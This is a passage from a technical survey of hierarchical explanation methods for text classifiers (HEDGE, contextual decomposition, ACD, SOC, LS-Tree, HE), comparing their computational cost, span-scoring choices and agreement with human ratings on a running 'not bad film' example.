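A text of n words has n − 1 possible cuts at the first step, and each later step has one fewer to score. If earlier scores are not reused, the total number of scores is (n − 1) + (n − 2) + … + 1 = n(n − 1)/2, or 190 for a text of 20 words. With two neighboring spans, each score takes up to 16 runs, which would give a maximum of 3,040 runs. But the first step has no neighboring spans and needs only four runs per cut, and the second has one neighbor and needs eight, so the maximum is 2,668.

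The HEDGE paper gives a much smaller amount of computation, proportional to n, but this figure appears in a discussion of how well the method scores words, and it fits only step 5. Scoring each span in that step takes one run, and the number of spans grows in proportion to the length of the text. Even these runs may be unnecessary, because the interaction scores already use the model's output for each piece with everything else masked, and a program can store those outputs and reuse them to score the spans.

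In the same passage, Chen and colleagues compare HEDGE with SampleShapley, which estimates Shapley values from randomly chosen orders of the words. They say that SampleShapley with 100 samples takes 200 times as much computation as HEDGE. We get this ratio by counting two model runs per sample for each word, one with the word and one without, against a single run for HEDGE to score the word. This leaves out the runs HEDGE needs to build the tree. The table includes them, using the limit of 16 runs for every cut.

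| Words in the text | Cuts to score | Runs to build HEDGE's tree (upper limit) | Runs for SampleShapley with 100 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 720 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 190 | 3,040 | 4,000 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 19,600 | 10,000 |
| 200 | 19,900 | 318,400 | 40,000 |

By this count, HEDGE needs fewer runs than SampleShapley for short sentences but can need more at around 25 words. For a 200-word review, building the tree could take eight times as many runs as SampleShapley. The comparison is somewhat unfair because HEDGE produces phrases as well as word scores, but the claimed advantage of 200 to 1 doesn't apply to the whole method. Chen and colleagues used only 2,000 of the 25,000 IMDB test reviews because of the computation involved.

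Storing outputs reduces the work in two ways. All cuts within the same span share the outputs in which both pieces are visible or both are masked, so up to half the runs for a long span are repeats. A cut also keeps its score from one step to the next if neither its span nor the neighboring spans have changed. This second saving is large when the cuts divide the text fairly evenly, but small when HEDGE takes one word at a time off the end, because the long remainder is then a new span at every step and all its cuts need new scores.

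Ju and colleagues' 2022 paper says HEDGE needs sampling, often with thousands of samples, and contrasts it with their own method, which merges words from the bottom up. The simplest version of their method takes about 3n² runs for n words, or 1,200 for 20 words, and about half that if the program stores outputs. Their method does seem to need less computation, but sampling doesn't explain the difference for the published version of HEDGE. With two neighbors, HEDGE tries all four combinations of masked and visible neighbors, with no random step. It needs more computation because each interaction score uses more outputs.

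Nie, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argue in *Hierarchical Explanations for Text Classification Models* that existing hierarchical methods are so slow that users may give up on them. Their method, HETSG, avoids going through every word interaction by first finding an important position in the text and then determining the direction of the interaction there. In tests on six datasets with three models, they found it more efficient than all the methods they compared it with.

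HEDGE users can also save time by stopping early. The first ten cuts of a 200-word text require scores for 1,945 possible cuts, about a tenth of the total, and leave eleven spans. These spans may be too long to serve as phrases, but users can see from them which parts of the review support the prediction, then split only the interesting ones.

### The case for splitting instead of merging

One could also use the same interaction score to build the tree from the bottom up, repeatedly merging the two adjacent spans that interact most strongly. Chen and colleagues tried this and found that it did worse than splitting. They attribute this to the bottom of the tree having many more pieces than the top, which makes the interaction scores there less accurate. Merging starts with these less accurate scores, and the errors accumulate.

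HEDGE's approximation makes this plausible. When a 20-word text is split into single words, each pair has 18 other pieces around it, and a neighborhood of two leaves out 16 of them. At the first cut from the top, there are no other pieces, so the score is exact. Masking also causes fewer problems near the top, where the classifier receives long stretches of text instead of a few words surrounded by padding.

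Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference between splitting and merging with "a waste of good performance", which an LSTM rates as negative. Splitting produces the phrase "waste of good" partway down the tree, where "waste" turns the positive "of good" negative. Merging joins "waste" and "good" only at the final step, when the whole text becomes one span.

This result may have a simpler explanation than accumulated errors. "Waste" and "good" are not adjacent, so a method that merges only adjacent spans can't measure their interaction until one of them has joined with "of". Splitting accounts for the interaction from the start, because any cut between "waste" and "good" separates them. Similarly, in "I would not say that this is a bad film", every cut between "not" and "bad" would score high if their interaction is strong and supports the predicted class. HEDGE would then tend to split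 off "I", "would" and "film" first, leaving "not say that this is a bad". If this explanation is right, part of the disadvantage of merging comes from the connecting rule, which allows only adjacent words to be merged.

The evidence for splitting is limited. The appendix with the "waste of good" example contains only one pair of trees, for one sentence, and no average over a dataset. The HEDGE paper also compares its trees with those of ACD, which merges upwards, but ACD also measures interactions and scores phrases differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of direction.

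Later results don't suggest that splitting is generally better. In 2023, Ju and colleagues compared HEDGE with their own bottom-up method on BERT. On short film reviews (SST-2), replacing the top-scored 20% of words with padding lowered the probability of the predicted class by an average of 0.467 for HEDGE and 0.590 for the leave-one-out version of their method. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of direction either, because their method also uses absolute interaction scores, can group non-adjacent words, and scores groups differently.

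In another, more relevant experiment, they restricted their method to merging adjacent groups, and it still did better than ordinary leave-one-out and a version that merged groups at random. Merging from single words can therefore produce useful trees. Their leave-one-out version measures an interaction while the rest of the text stays visible, so it avoids the nearly empty inputs that HEDGE's score uses at the bottom of the tree. The weakness that Chen and colleagues found may come from their approximation more than from merging in general.

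### What a greedy search can miss

HEDGE works greedily, taking the best cut available at each step and never undoing an earlier one. If an early cut separates "not" from "bad", the phrase "not bad" can't appear lower in the hierarchy, however strongly the words interact.

To judge whether a different series of cuts would have been better, we need a measure for the whole tree. Adding up the interaction scores of all the cuts doesn't work, because the total is the same for every tree if the surrounding text stays masked. In the running example, taking off "film" first gives 0.00 + 0.80, and taking off "not" first gives 0.85 − 0.05, so both trees total 0.80. The trees differ only in how early they break each interaction, so we can multiply each score by the number of words in the span being cut and prefer the tree with the lower total. The first tree's total is then 3 × 0.00 + 2 × 0.80 = 1.60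 and the second's is 3 × 0.85 − 2 × 0.05 = 2.45, so the first tree, which keeps "not bad" together longer, is better.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *PE*, use a cost function of this kind, taken from earlier work on clustering. For each pair of words, it multiplies a measure of similarity by the number of words in the smallest group that contains both. To keep the cost low, similar words should therefore share a small group. They derive from this cost a fast procedure for building the tree from the bottom up.

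A greedy search can miss the tree with the lowest total, where each cut adds its interaction score times the number of words in the phrase being cut. Suppose a text has four words, the interactions between adjacent words are 0.10, 0.12 and 0.11 from left to right, and no other words interact. HEDGE splits off the first word, then the last, then separates the middle two, for a total of 4 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.11 + 2 × 0.12 = 0.97. Cutting in the middle first gives 4 × 0.12 + 2 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.11 = 0.90 and produces two phrases of two words each. A difference of 0.02 between two scores determines which phrases the reader sees, and a different way of masking words could easily reverse it. When the two lowest scores at an early step are this close, it is worth building the tree both ways and trusting only the phrases that appear in both.

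A 20-word text has about 1.8 billion possible trees of adjacent spans, too many to check one by one. But if the surrounding text always stays masked, the interaction scores for all these trees depend on only 211 model outputs, one for each of the 210 spans and one for a blank text. A program can find the lowest-scoring tree for every two-word span, use those to find the lowest-scoring tree for every three-word span, and continue up to the whole text. This takes far fewer model runs than HEDGE's limit of 2,668 and always finds the lowest-scoring tree. But it ignores how the surrounding words change an interaction, which HEDGE's averaging partly captures.

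## Scoring a span

HEDGE scores a span by showing it to the classifier alone, with padding in place of every other word. The margin score is the output for the predicted class minus the highest output for any other class:

margin score = f(predicted class) − highest f(other class)

The predicted class is the one the classifier chose for the full text, even if it would choose a different one for the span. Chen and colleagues describe the score as the distance from the prediction boundary, where the predicted class ties with the highest-scoring other class. The score is positive if the classifier would put the span in the same class as the full text, and negative if it wouldn't.

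With two classes, the score is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the predicted class. It runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when p is 0.50. In the running example:

| Span | Probability of positive | Margin score |
|---|---|---|
| not bad film | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| not bad | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| film | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| not | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| bad | 0.10 | −0.80 |

This distance is a gap between probabilities. It doesn't measure how many words someone would have to change to reverse the prediction, and it hides differences between very confident outputs. Spans with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.998 have margin scores of 0.96 and 0.996, but their logit gaps are 3.9 and 6.2.

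With three or more classes, the margin score also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. Suppose a classifier labels a news article as business. One span gives business 0.50, politics 0.45 and sports 0.05, so its margin score is 0.05. Another gives 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, so its margin score is 0.25. The probability of business is the same, but the first span is almost equally good evidence for politics. The most probable other class can also change from span to span, so a display should name it.

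### What a span shown alone leaves out

"Bad" scores −0.80 here and would score about the same in any other text, so readers of a tree can see "bad" start out negative and the phrase turn positive when "not" joins it. But the margin score doesn't measure how much the prediction depends on a span. "Not" scores only −0.20, although removing it from the full text lowers the output from 0.85 to 0.10. Negations, intensifiers and conjunctions mostly act on other words, so scoring them alone tends to understate their role.

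A phrase can also score highly when it has no effect on the prediction. Suppose a classifier ignores everything before "but", so it gives "great cast but dull" the same output as "dull". "Great cast" still gets a strongly positive score because it is scored without "but". A reader could discover this only by noticing that "great cast but dull" scores no higher than "dull".

### When a blank text favors one class

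The margin score does not correct for the classifier's output on a blank text. If the classifier gives the predicted class a probability of 0.80 on a blank text, a neutral word that leaves this unchanged scores +0.60. A word that lowers it to 0.70 is evidence against the predicted class, but still scores +0.40. When the same classifier predicts the other class for another text, neutral words score −0.60 and most of the tree seems to contradict the prediction.

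There is some reason to expect a neutral output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that an input of zeros gives zero for every class if the network has no bias terms and its activation functions pass through zero. Most networks have bias terms, but the paper reports that their outputs are often still close to zero. It also describes zero as an arbitrary choice of blank input, and the vector for a padding token isn't necessarily all zeros.

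The simplest correction is to subtract the blank text's output, as Tsang and colleagues do in ArchAttribute. This correction takes one more run of the classifier and works with probabilities as well as logits. In the running example, the scores are 0.35 for the whole text, 0.30 for "not bad", 0.05 for "film", −0.10 for "not" and −0.40 for "bad". These are half the margin scores, because the blank text's probability is 0.50.

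With this correction, a reader can also calculate the interaction between the two pieces at each cut, which HEDGE's output omits. A span's corrected score equals the sum of its two pieces' corrected scores plus their interaction. For "not bad", the interaction is 0.30 − (−0.10) − (−0.40) = 0.80, measured with all other text masked. The same subtraction with two-class margin scores gives twice the interaction, minus the blank text's margin score, so it is misleading whenever the blank text favors a class.

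Tsang and colleagues proved that if a text's word groups don't overlap or interact, their ArchAttribute scores add up to the total change from the blank text, a property they call completeness. In the running example, the middle row of the tree adds up to the whole change, 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35. The bottom row adds up to −0.45, and the missing 0.80 is the interaction between "not" and "bad". A large gap shows that a row has broken up an important phrase. A small gap is less informative, because positive and negative interactions can cancel.

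The correction subtracts the same amount from every span in a text, so it doesn't change their ranking. With two classes, the probability, the margin score and the corrected probability all rank the spans the same way. Tests that remove the top-scored words therefore can't show whether the correction is needed. The correction can change a score's sign, which usually determines the color a reader sees.

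Subtracting one number may be too crude, because a classifier's bias can depend on how much of the text is missing. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, give the example of a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor" but relabels "healthy" when irrelevant parts are masked, although the tumor is still visible. They found that the severity of this bias correlates strongly with the fraction of the input masked. In a tree, that fraction ranges from zero for the whole text to nearly everything for a single word.

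Their remedy, MCal, adjusts the classifier's logits without changing the classifier. It multiplies the logits by a matrix and adds a constant for each class, both fitted so that masked inputs tend to get the class the classifier gave the originals. Using a separate adjustment for each masking rate reduced the bias further, including for the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical questions. However, the language tests masked at most 90% of the words, and keeping only one word of a 20-word text masks 95%. An explanation made with MCal also describes the classifier together with the adjustment, not the classifier alone.

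Another approach is to train a model from the start to recognize missing words. The model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) learned to predict masked tokens at every position, so its mask token came to represent missing information. Models that generate text one token at a time have no token trained this way.

### Following a phrase through the network

Contextual decomposition (CD) avoids fragments by always running the network on the full text. It splits every activation into a sum of two parts: β, which comes from the phrase alone, and γ, which comes from the other words and their interactions with the phrase. At the last layer, β produces one number per class, and Murdoch and colleagues interpret these numbers like logistic regression coefficients. With two classes, they display the difference between the two.

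Each type of operation has its own rule:

- **Linear layers.** CD multiplies β and γ separately by the layer's weights. The original version sets the bias term aside until the next operation.
- **Products.** An LSTM multiplies signals together in its gates. CD expands each product and assigns to β the terms that involve only the phrase, or the phrase and a bias term. Any term that mixes the phrase with other words goes to γ.
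- **Activation functions.** CD averages the change that β causes when γ is present and the change it causes when γ is absent.

For an activation function σ and a bias term b, the last rule is:

new β = ½[σ(β + γ + b) − σ(γ + b)] + ½[σ(β + b) − σ(b)]

This is a Shapley value with two players, the phrase and the rest of the text, where the bias term is always present.

When Singh and colleagues extended CD to other networks for ACD, they found that rules of this kind did badly on deep image classifiers, so they made two changes. They divide each bias term between β and γ in proportion to the absolute sizes of the two parts. For the activation function ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, the new β is ReLU(β). Scoring a span takes about as much computation as one ordinary run of the network.

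The two activation rules can give different results. Suppose the phrase's part is 2 and there is no bias term:

| Rest of the text (γ) | ReLU output | Phrase's share in CD | Phrase's share in ACD |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

ACD's rule gives the phrase the share it would have if everything else were zero. In a ReLU network with no bias terms or pooling layers, the ACD score is therefore exactly the network's output when zeros replace the other words. Singh and colleagues call scoring a piece by itself "build-up". In their image classifier example, CD resembles build-up in the early layers and departs from it later. The margin score is also a form of build-up, so ACD is closer to the margin score than the internal calculations suggest.

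When Murdoch and colleagues applied CD to LSTMs, it scored "my favorite" in "used to be my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. Leave-one-out and other word-scoring methods had handled this phrase badly. They also collected film reviews containing a long phrase whose sentiment was the opposite of the review's. CD scored 0.74 and the next best method 0.61, on a scale where 1 means that a method completely separates the positive phrases from the negative ones.

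The two parts always add up to the network's output, but this doesn't show that CD has divided the output correctly, because any other division would also add up. *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) describes CD as an approximation and identifies one source of error in how it divides credit between a phrase and its interactions with other words.

Researchers have since adapted CD to transformers, mostly to study parts of the network instead of phrases. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) added rules for self-attention, which calculate the phrase's attention weights from its own parts of the attention scores, then use those weights to combine its parts of the values. The method finds circuits, the subnetworks responsible for particular tasks, in seconds instead of hours. On three tasks, these circuits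 closely matched ones researchers had worked out by hand.

*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) applies this method to models for low-resource languages and points out that it ranks attention heads only by the size of their contributions, so it can select heads that work against the correct label. A span score for readers has to keep the sign, which shows whether the span supports or opposes a label.

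*DePass* (2025) uses a similar method that splits each activation into any number of parts. When a layer rescales its input, DePass divides every part by the scale of the whole activation, so a part's size depends on the other parts. This is appropriate for measuring what a phrase contributed in one text, but not for comparing the phrase's scores across texts.

### Averaging over other contexts

Jin and colleagues want scores that can be compared in this way. They require non-additivity, meaning that a phrase's score is not the sum of its words' scores, and context independence, meaning that a phrase gets the same score in every text. They require context independence because a tree should show how two phrases interact, and that interaction is miscalculated if the score for "interesting" already includes the effect of "not".

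Jin and colleagues show from the formulas that CD and ACD are not context independent. CD's activation rule contains γ, which is why the phrase's share in the table above changes from 1 to 2 when the rest of the text changes. ACD's activation rule doesn't contain γ, but its bias rule does. If the phrase's part is 2 and the bias term is 1, the phrase gets 0.40 of the bias when γ is −3 and 0.67 when γ is 1. This proves that context can affect the scores, but doesn't establish that the effect is large.

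The margin score meets both requirements, apart from possible effects of the span's position and the amount of padding. Jin and colleagues' objection to scoring a phrase alone is that it relies on the classifier responding sensibly to fragments unlike its training data. They instead define a phrase's importance as the average effect of masking it in the texts where it might occur. Most phrases are too rare in the training data to calculate this directly, so sampling and occlusion (SOC) generates the contexts:

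1. Mask the N words around the phrase.
2. Fill the gap with words from a language model trained on the classifier's training data, and repeat this K times.
3. Run the classifier on each of the K texts, then run it again with padding in place of the phrase.
4. Subtract the second output from the first in each pair, and average the differences.

Jin and colleagues used N = 10 and K = 20, which takes 40 classifier runs per phrase. Scoring all 39 spans of a 20-word tree would take 1,560 runs. In the example for "bad" below, the first row comes from the running example, and the other contexts and outputs are made up. The outputs are probabilities, although Jin and colleagues use logits.

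| Text with "bad" | Output | Output with "bad" masked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| not bad film | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| very bad film | 0.08 | 0.58 | −0.50 |
| a bad joke | 0.12 | 0.46 | −0.34 |
| such bad acting | 0.07 | 0.52 | −0.45 |

The average is −0.21, so "bad" gets a negative score even though it raises the output in the text we're explaining. The size of the score depends on how often the language model generates negations.

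SOC is only approximately context independent, because it leaves words more than N places from the phrase unchanged. Those words can also hide the phrase's effect. If a long review contains plenty of other negative evidence, masking "bad" may barely change the model's output in any of the samples. Jin and colleagues suggest using Shapley values instead of simple masking in such cases. Masking a long phrase also produces unnatural text. They considered using the language model to fill that gap too, but found no evidence that this improved the results.

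Their other method, sampling and contextual decomposition (SCD), uses the same samples inside the network. At each activation function, it averages how much removing β changes the function's output across the sampled contexts. In the ReLU example, where β is 2, sampled values of −3, 1 and 3 for γ give changes of 0, 2 and 2, so the phrase's share is 1.33. SCD needs access to the network's activations, whereas SOC needs only its outputs.

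### How the scores compare with outside references

Jin and colleagues tested these methods by correlating their scores with two references. For single words, the reference was the coefficients of a linear classifier that ignores word order. For phrases, it was people's sentiment ratings in SST-2, the dataset of short film reviews. They did not train their classifiers on the rated phrases. The table shows the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement:

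| Method | BERT, words | BERT, phrases | LSTM, words | LSTM, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking the phrase in the full text | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Feeding the phrase alone ("direct feed") | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| GradSHAP | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.54 |
| CD | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| ACD | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Averaging over contexts from the training data | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
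| SCD | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| SOC | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

For the LSTM, direct feed, which gives the model only the phrase, worked about as well as SOC and SCD on phrases. Sampling contexts helps mainly with BERT. GradSHAP uses gradients to score single tokens, so its phrase scores are sums of word scores. It still matched SCD on BERT phrases and did much better than CD, ACD and direct feed. An additive score can therefore agree well with people's ratings of phrases.

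The low figures for ACD on the LSTM may come from using a rule that Singh and colleagues wrote for ReLU. ReLU gives zero for an input of zero, but LSTM gates use the sigmoid function, which gives 0.5. If Jin and colleagues applied the rule to those gates, even a phrase with no effect would get a share of 0.5. CD's results also vary between studies. Murdoch and colleagues reported a word correlation of 0.76 on the same reviews, well above the 0.51 for leave-one-out, but in Jin and colleagues' table CD is slightly below leave-one-out.

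Two other datasets, Yelp reviews and TACRED, had references only for words. In TACRED, the classifier identifies how two entities in a sentence, such as people or organizations, are related.

| Method | Yelp, BERT | Yelp, LSTM | TACRED, BERT | TACRED, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking the word in the full text | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Direct feed | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| GradSHAP | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
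| CD | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| ACD | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Averaging over contexts from the training data | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| SCD | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| SOC | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.74 |

These correlations don't measure faithfulness, because neither reference depends on the classifier being explained. If BERT had learned to treat "film" as negative, a faithful method would give "film" a negative score, and its correlation would fall. The newsgroup classifier's reliance on "Posting" is a real example of a classifier learning such an association.

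Using a linear classifier's coefficients as the reference for words also favors some methods. Each word has one coefficient for all texts, so scores averaged over contexts will tend to correlate with the coefficients better than scores that correctly report a word's effect in one sentence. That may be why averaging over contexts from the training data reached 0.91 on Yelp. The correlations can still help spot failures. CD's correlation for BERT on TACRED was 0.01, and it is hard to believe that scores so unrelated to the coefficients describe how a working classifier uses words.

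Direct feed is close to HEDGE's margin score, since both use the output for a span shown alone, but they remove the other words differently. For BERT, Jin and colleagues blocked attention to everything except the phrase and the marker at the start of the text, while HEDGE uses padding. Direct feed's correlation of 0.20 for words therefore gives reason to doubt the margin score, but does not measure it directly.

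The method of removing a span can greatly affect its score. *OmniTrace* (2026), which traces the answers of multimodal language models back to their sources, compares two ways of hiding a random text passage. Replacing the passage's tokens with an average vector lowered the log-probability of the answer by 1.70 per token, regardless of the passage, while replacing them with blank tokens lowered it by 0.03. Anyone using HEDGE with BERT can calculate the margin scores with both padding and blocked attention, and distrust spans whose scores change sign.

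Subtracting the blank text's output is unlikely to fix the problem. When Jin and colleagues ran SOC with padding instead of sampled words around the phrase, the correlations were much lower. If the padding covered the whole context, this version would be the same as the blank-corrected score. ArchAttribute's high correlation with people's phrase ratings can't be compared with direct feed's 0.49, because Tsang and colleagues left out the middle of the range, which usually raises a correlation.

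Jin and colleagues also built a case where direct feed was bound to fail. They trained an LSTM on the usual reviews and on single words with reversed labels. It was as accurate on reviews as the original, but direct feed's correlations fell to −0.38 for words and 0.09 for phrases, while SOC and SCD stayed above 0.60 and 0.55. Direct feed correctly showed that this classifier treated a positive word as negative when the word was its only input. But that behavior had little to do with how it classified whole reviews, and a margin score would be misleading for the same reason.

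### Choosing a score

The scores for "bad" in the running example differ even in sign because they answer different questions:

| Question | Score | Value for "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Which class would the classifier choose for this span alone? | Margin score | −0.80 |
| How does the span change the output for a blank text? | Output minus blank output | −0.40 |
| How does the span usually affect the output in similar texts? | SOC | −0.21 |
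| How much does this prediction depend on the span? | Leave-one-out | 0.45 |

CD and its relatives show how a phrase's influence passes through the layers of a network, which none of these scores can do, but they require access to the activations. Two networks that always give the same outputs can also get different CD scores. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) lists six formal conditions for such scores, including completeness and giving equal scores to networks with identical outputs. CD and SCD meet none of the six, and SOC meets only the one about identical outputs. Tsang and colleagues proved that ArchAttribute meets all of them for groups that don't overlap. But the main risk with ArchAttribute and the margin score is that the classifier may not respond sensibly to fragments, and these conditions don't test for that.

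For a HEDGE tree, the blank-corrected score is a better default than the margin score, because it takes only one extra run and shows the interaction broken by each cut. The margin score is still the right one for showing which class the classifier would give a span. If the explanation depends on a few phrases, those are worth scoring with SOC as well, at 40 runs each. When SOC gives a phrase the opposite sign, the classifier probably treats the phrase differently on its own than in a full text.

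## Building the tree upwards, and joining words that are not adjacent

Agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD) starts from single words and grows them into phrases. Singh and colleagues published these steps:

1. Score every word with contextual decomposition (CD) and put the words in a queue, highest score first.
2. Take the top groups from the queue and add them to the tree. At first these are all single words.
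3. Extend each of them by one adjacent word.
4. Put the extended phrases in the queue, ranked by how much the score changes (the new phrase's score minus the old phrase's score).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the tree covers the text.

The procedure works with any method that scores groups of words. The table shows it applied to "not bad film", one group at a time, with blank-corrected scores (the output for a phrase minus the output for a blank text) instead of CD scores.

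| Step | Group taken | Rank score | Extension added to the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | film | 0.05 | bad film (−0.45) |
| 2 | not | −0.10 | not bad (0.40) |
| 3 | not bad | 0.40 | not bad film (0.05) |
| 4 | not bad film | 0.05 | none |

Once the procedure has reached "not", the phrase "not bad" goes to the front of the queue. But "bad film" is still at the end of the queue, and it can't belong to the same tree because it overlaps "not bad". The published listing runs until the queue is empty and has no step that discards such overlapping phrases, so implementers have to add one.

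They also have to decide how many groups to take at once. Singh and colleagues say they take all groups "within k%" of the highest score, with k = 90 for text, but their listing uses a different rule, taking the top k percentile. The first rule has no clear meaning when the highest score is negative, as at step 2.

More seriously, the ranking subtracts the old phrase's score but not the added word's, so it isn't an interaction score. "Not bad" ranks at 0.40 when the procedure starts with "not" and adds "bad", and would rank at 0.70 if it started with "bad", although the interaction is 0.80 either way. The ranking also favors joining a strongly positive word to its neighbors, even when they don't interact at all. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks* (Singh, Ha and Yu, 2021) describes the ranking as the difference between the combined group and "the original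 groups", which could mean subtracting both scores. That would give a true interaction score with no extra computation.

ACD never needs more than one CD score per span, or 210 for a 20-word text, compared with up to 2,668 runs for HEDGE.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Building Interpretable Interaction Trees for Deep NLP Models*, also merge adjacent pieces but use Shapley values to choose which ones. To measure the interaction between two words, they calculate the Shapley value of the pair as a single player and subtract the value each word would have if the other were absent. For "not" and "bad" this is 0.30 − (−0.125) − (−0.425) = 0.85, the same as the Shapley interaction index. They then divide the absolute interaction by the sum of the absolute values of that interaction, the interactions with the neighbors on either side, and the two pieces' own Shapley values. The ratio is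 0.85/(0.85 + 0.00 + 0.308 + 0.008) = 0.73 for "not bad" and zero for "bad film".

### Trees from a parser

A parser can supply the tree before the classifier runs. *LS-Tree* (Chen and Jordan, 2019) uses a constituency parser, which divides a sentence into nested grammatical phrases. It runs the classifier once for each phrase and word in the tree, replacing the rest of the sentence with padding, and subtracts the output for a blank text. It then uses least squares to find the word scores whose sums come closest to these values. To score the interaction in a phrase, the method leaves out all larger phrases containing that phrase and measures how the word scores change when the phrase's own value is added to the calculation.

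LS-Tree uses log-probabilities, but it can also be applied to the probabilities in the running example. If the parser groups "not bad", the fitted scores are 0.20 for "not", −0.10 for "bad" and 0.15 for "film". The signed interaction score is 0.53 for "not bad" and 0.17 for the whole text. The score for the whole text is misleading, because "not bad" and "film" don't interact when shown without other text. Least squares absorbs only part of the interaction inside "not bad", and the rest appears one level up. High scores near the top of an LS-Tree explanation can therefore come from a phrase further down.

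The method needs little computation, with at most 40 model runs for 20 words, plus matrix algebra whose running time grows with the cube of the length. It measures interactions only between phrases that share a parent in the parse. For longer reviews, Chen and Jordan parse each sentence separately and leave out interactions between sentences.

A fixed tree makes it easy to compare models, because every model gets scores for the same phrases. Chen and Jordan looked at three Yelp reviews containing "while". In BERT, the interaction score for the phrase formed around "while" was 2.17 times the average where the word meant "whereas", but 0.06 and 0.08 times the average in the two reviews where it referred to time. An LSTM separated the meanings less clearly, with scores of 2.16 times the average for "whereas" and 1.76 and 0.47 times the average for the two references to time.

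Jin and colleagues used parse trees for SST-2 because the human ratings they compared SOC with were given to the phrases in those trees. For TACRED, where they had no ready-made tree, they used ACD's clustering. With a threshold on the scores, the clustering identified "a sister" followed by a person's name as evidence for an LSTM's prediction that two people were siblings.

When a parser builds the tree, the tree's shape gives no information about the classifier. A classifier that ignores negation gets the same tree as one that handles it well, and only the scores can differ. The parse can also leave out a phrase that matters to the classifier. HEDGE found "waste of good" inside "a waste of good performance", but a correct parse wouldn't contain "waste of good" because it isn't a grammatical unit. Zhang and colleagues make the same objection to LS-Tree, that its structure is predefined and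 not learned from the network.

Recent work also takes the tree as given, but uses it to save computation. A reward model scores a language model's responses during training, and *SCAR* (2025) divides that score among the phrases of the response. It groups words with a constituency parser and calculates Owen values, which are Shapley values averaged over only those orders that keep each group's words together. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026), which explains image classifiers, gives an example with 50 features. Exact Shapley values require about 10^15 model outputs, and a three-level hierarchy reduces this to 4,096. *ShapBPT* (2026) applies the same idea to image regions, with a tree that follows the picture's contents.

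Owen values still give one number per word, and a group's value is the sum of its words' values, so they don't show interactions. In the running example they are 0.30, 0.00 and 0.05 if "not bad" forms a group, and 0.325, 0.00 and 0.025 if "bad film" does. Using the wrong tree barely changes the scores, which is convenient for scoring words, but it also means that a bad grouping can't be detected from the scores.

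### The argument over the connecting rule

HEDGE, ACD and the trees of Zhang and colleagues all follow the connecting rule. Ju and colleagues reject it because self-attention relates all pairs of words in parallel and many tasks depend on words that are far apart.

The argument from self-attention is weaker than it looks, because a trained model that can combine any two words may still combine mostly neighbors. Jin and colleagues found that their scores improved as they sampled more of the context around a phrase, then leveled off, which they take as consistent with their hypothesis that distant words usually don't interact. Zhang and colleagues report that ignoring pairs of distant pieces had very little effect on their ratios.

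This evidence supports the rule as a reasonable approximation for sentiment. But SST-2 reviews average only about 20 words, so few of their words are far apart. Even with a low average, a few distant pairs could still decide a particular prediction.

The argument based on tasks is much stronger. In natural language inference, the classifier reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The evidence is usually a relation between the two sentences. In an example from Ju and colleagues (2022), "don't know" in one sentence and "know exactly" in the other together support "contradiction". Under the connecting rule, the smallest span that contains both phrases also contains everything between them, so the contradiction would appear only near the top of the tree, in a span too long to show what caused it.

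The adjacency rule matters less when the words are close together. The paper that introduced Poincaré Explanation argues against the rule with the sentence "Even in moments of sorrow, certain memories can evoke happiness", in which "Even" and "sorrow" aren't adjacent. But the five-word span "Even in moments of sorrow" contains both words and is easier to read than the pair.

### HE: merging any two groups

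Ju and colleagues' method, HE, starts with single words and repeatedly merges the two groups that most affect each other's scores. It works with an existing scoring method, such as leave-one-out or LIME. The interaction of groups A and B is:

|score of A − score of A with B removed| + |score of B − score of B with A removed|

In "not bad film", "not" has a leave-one-out score of 0.75. If "bad" is already gone, removing "not" raises the output from 0.40 to 0.55, so the score of "not" falls by 0.90 to −0.15. The score of "bad" also falls by 0.90, from 0.45 to −0.45, when "not" is removed first. The pair's interaction is the sum of these two changes, 1.80. The other two pairs score 0.10 each, so HE merges "not" and "bad" first.

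Ju and colleagues proved in 2022 that the two changes are always equal with leave-one-out, so the score is then twice the absolute marginal interaction, measured with the rest of the text visible. They describe HEDGE's score as a special case of theirs, but HEDGE also averages over settings where neighboring spans are masked.

Because HE takes the absolute value, it treats redundant and complementary words alike. In one of Ju and colleagues' examples, LIME gives "Buffet" in one sentence a high score, which falls sharply when "buffet" is removed from the other sentence. This pair would merge early, but so would two synonyms that each make the other unnecessary. The sign distinguishes the two cases, and an implementer can save it before taking the absolute value.

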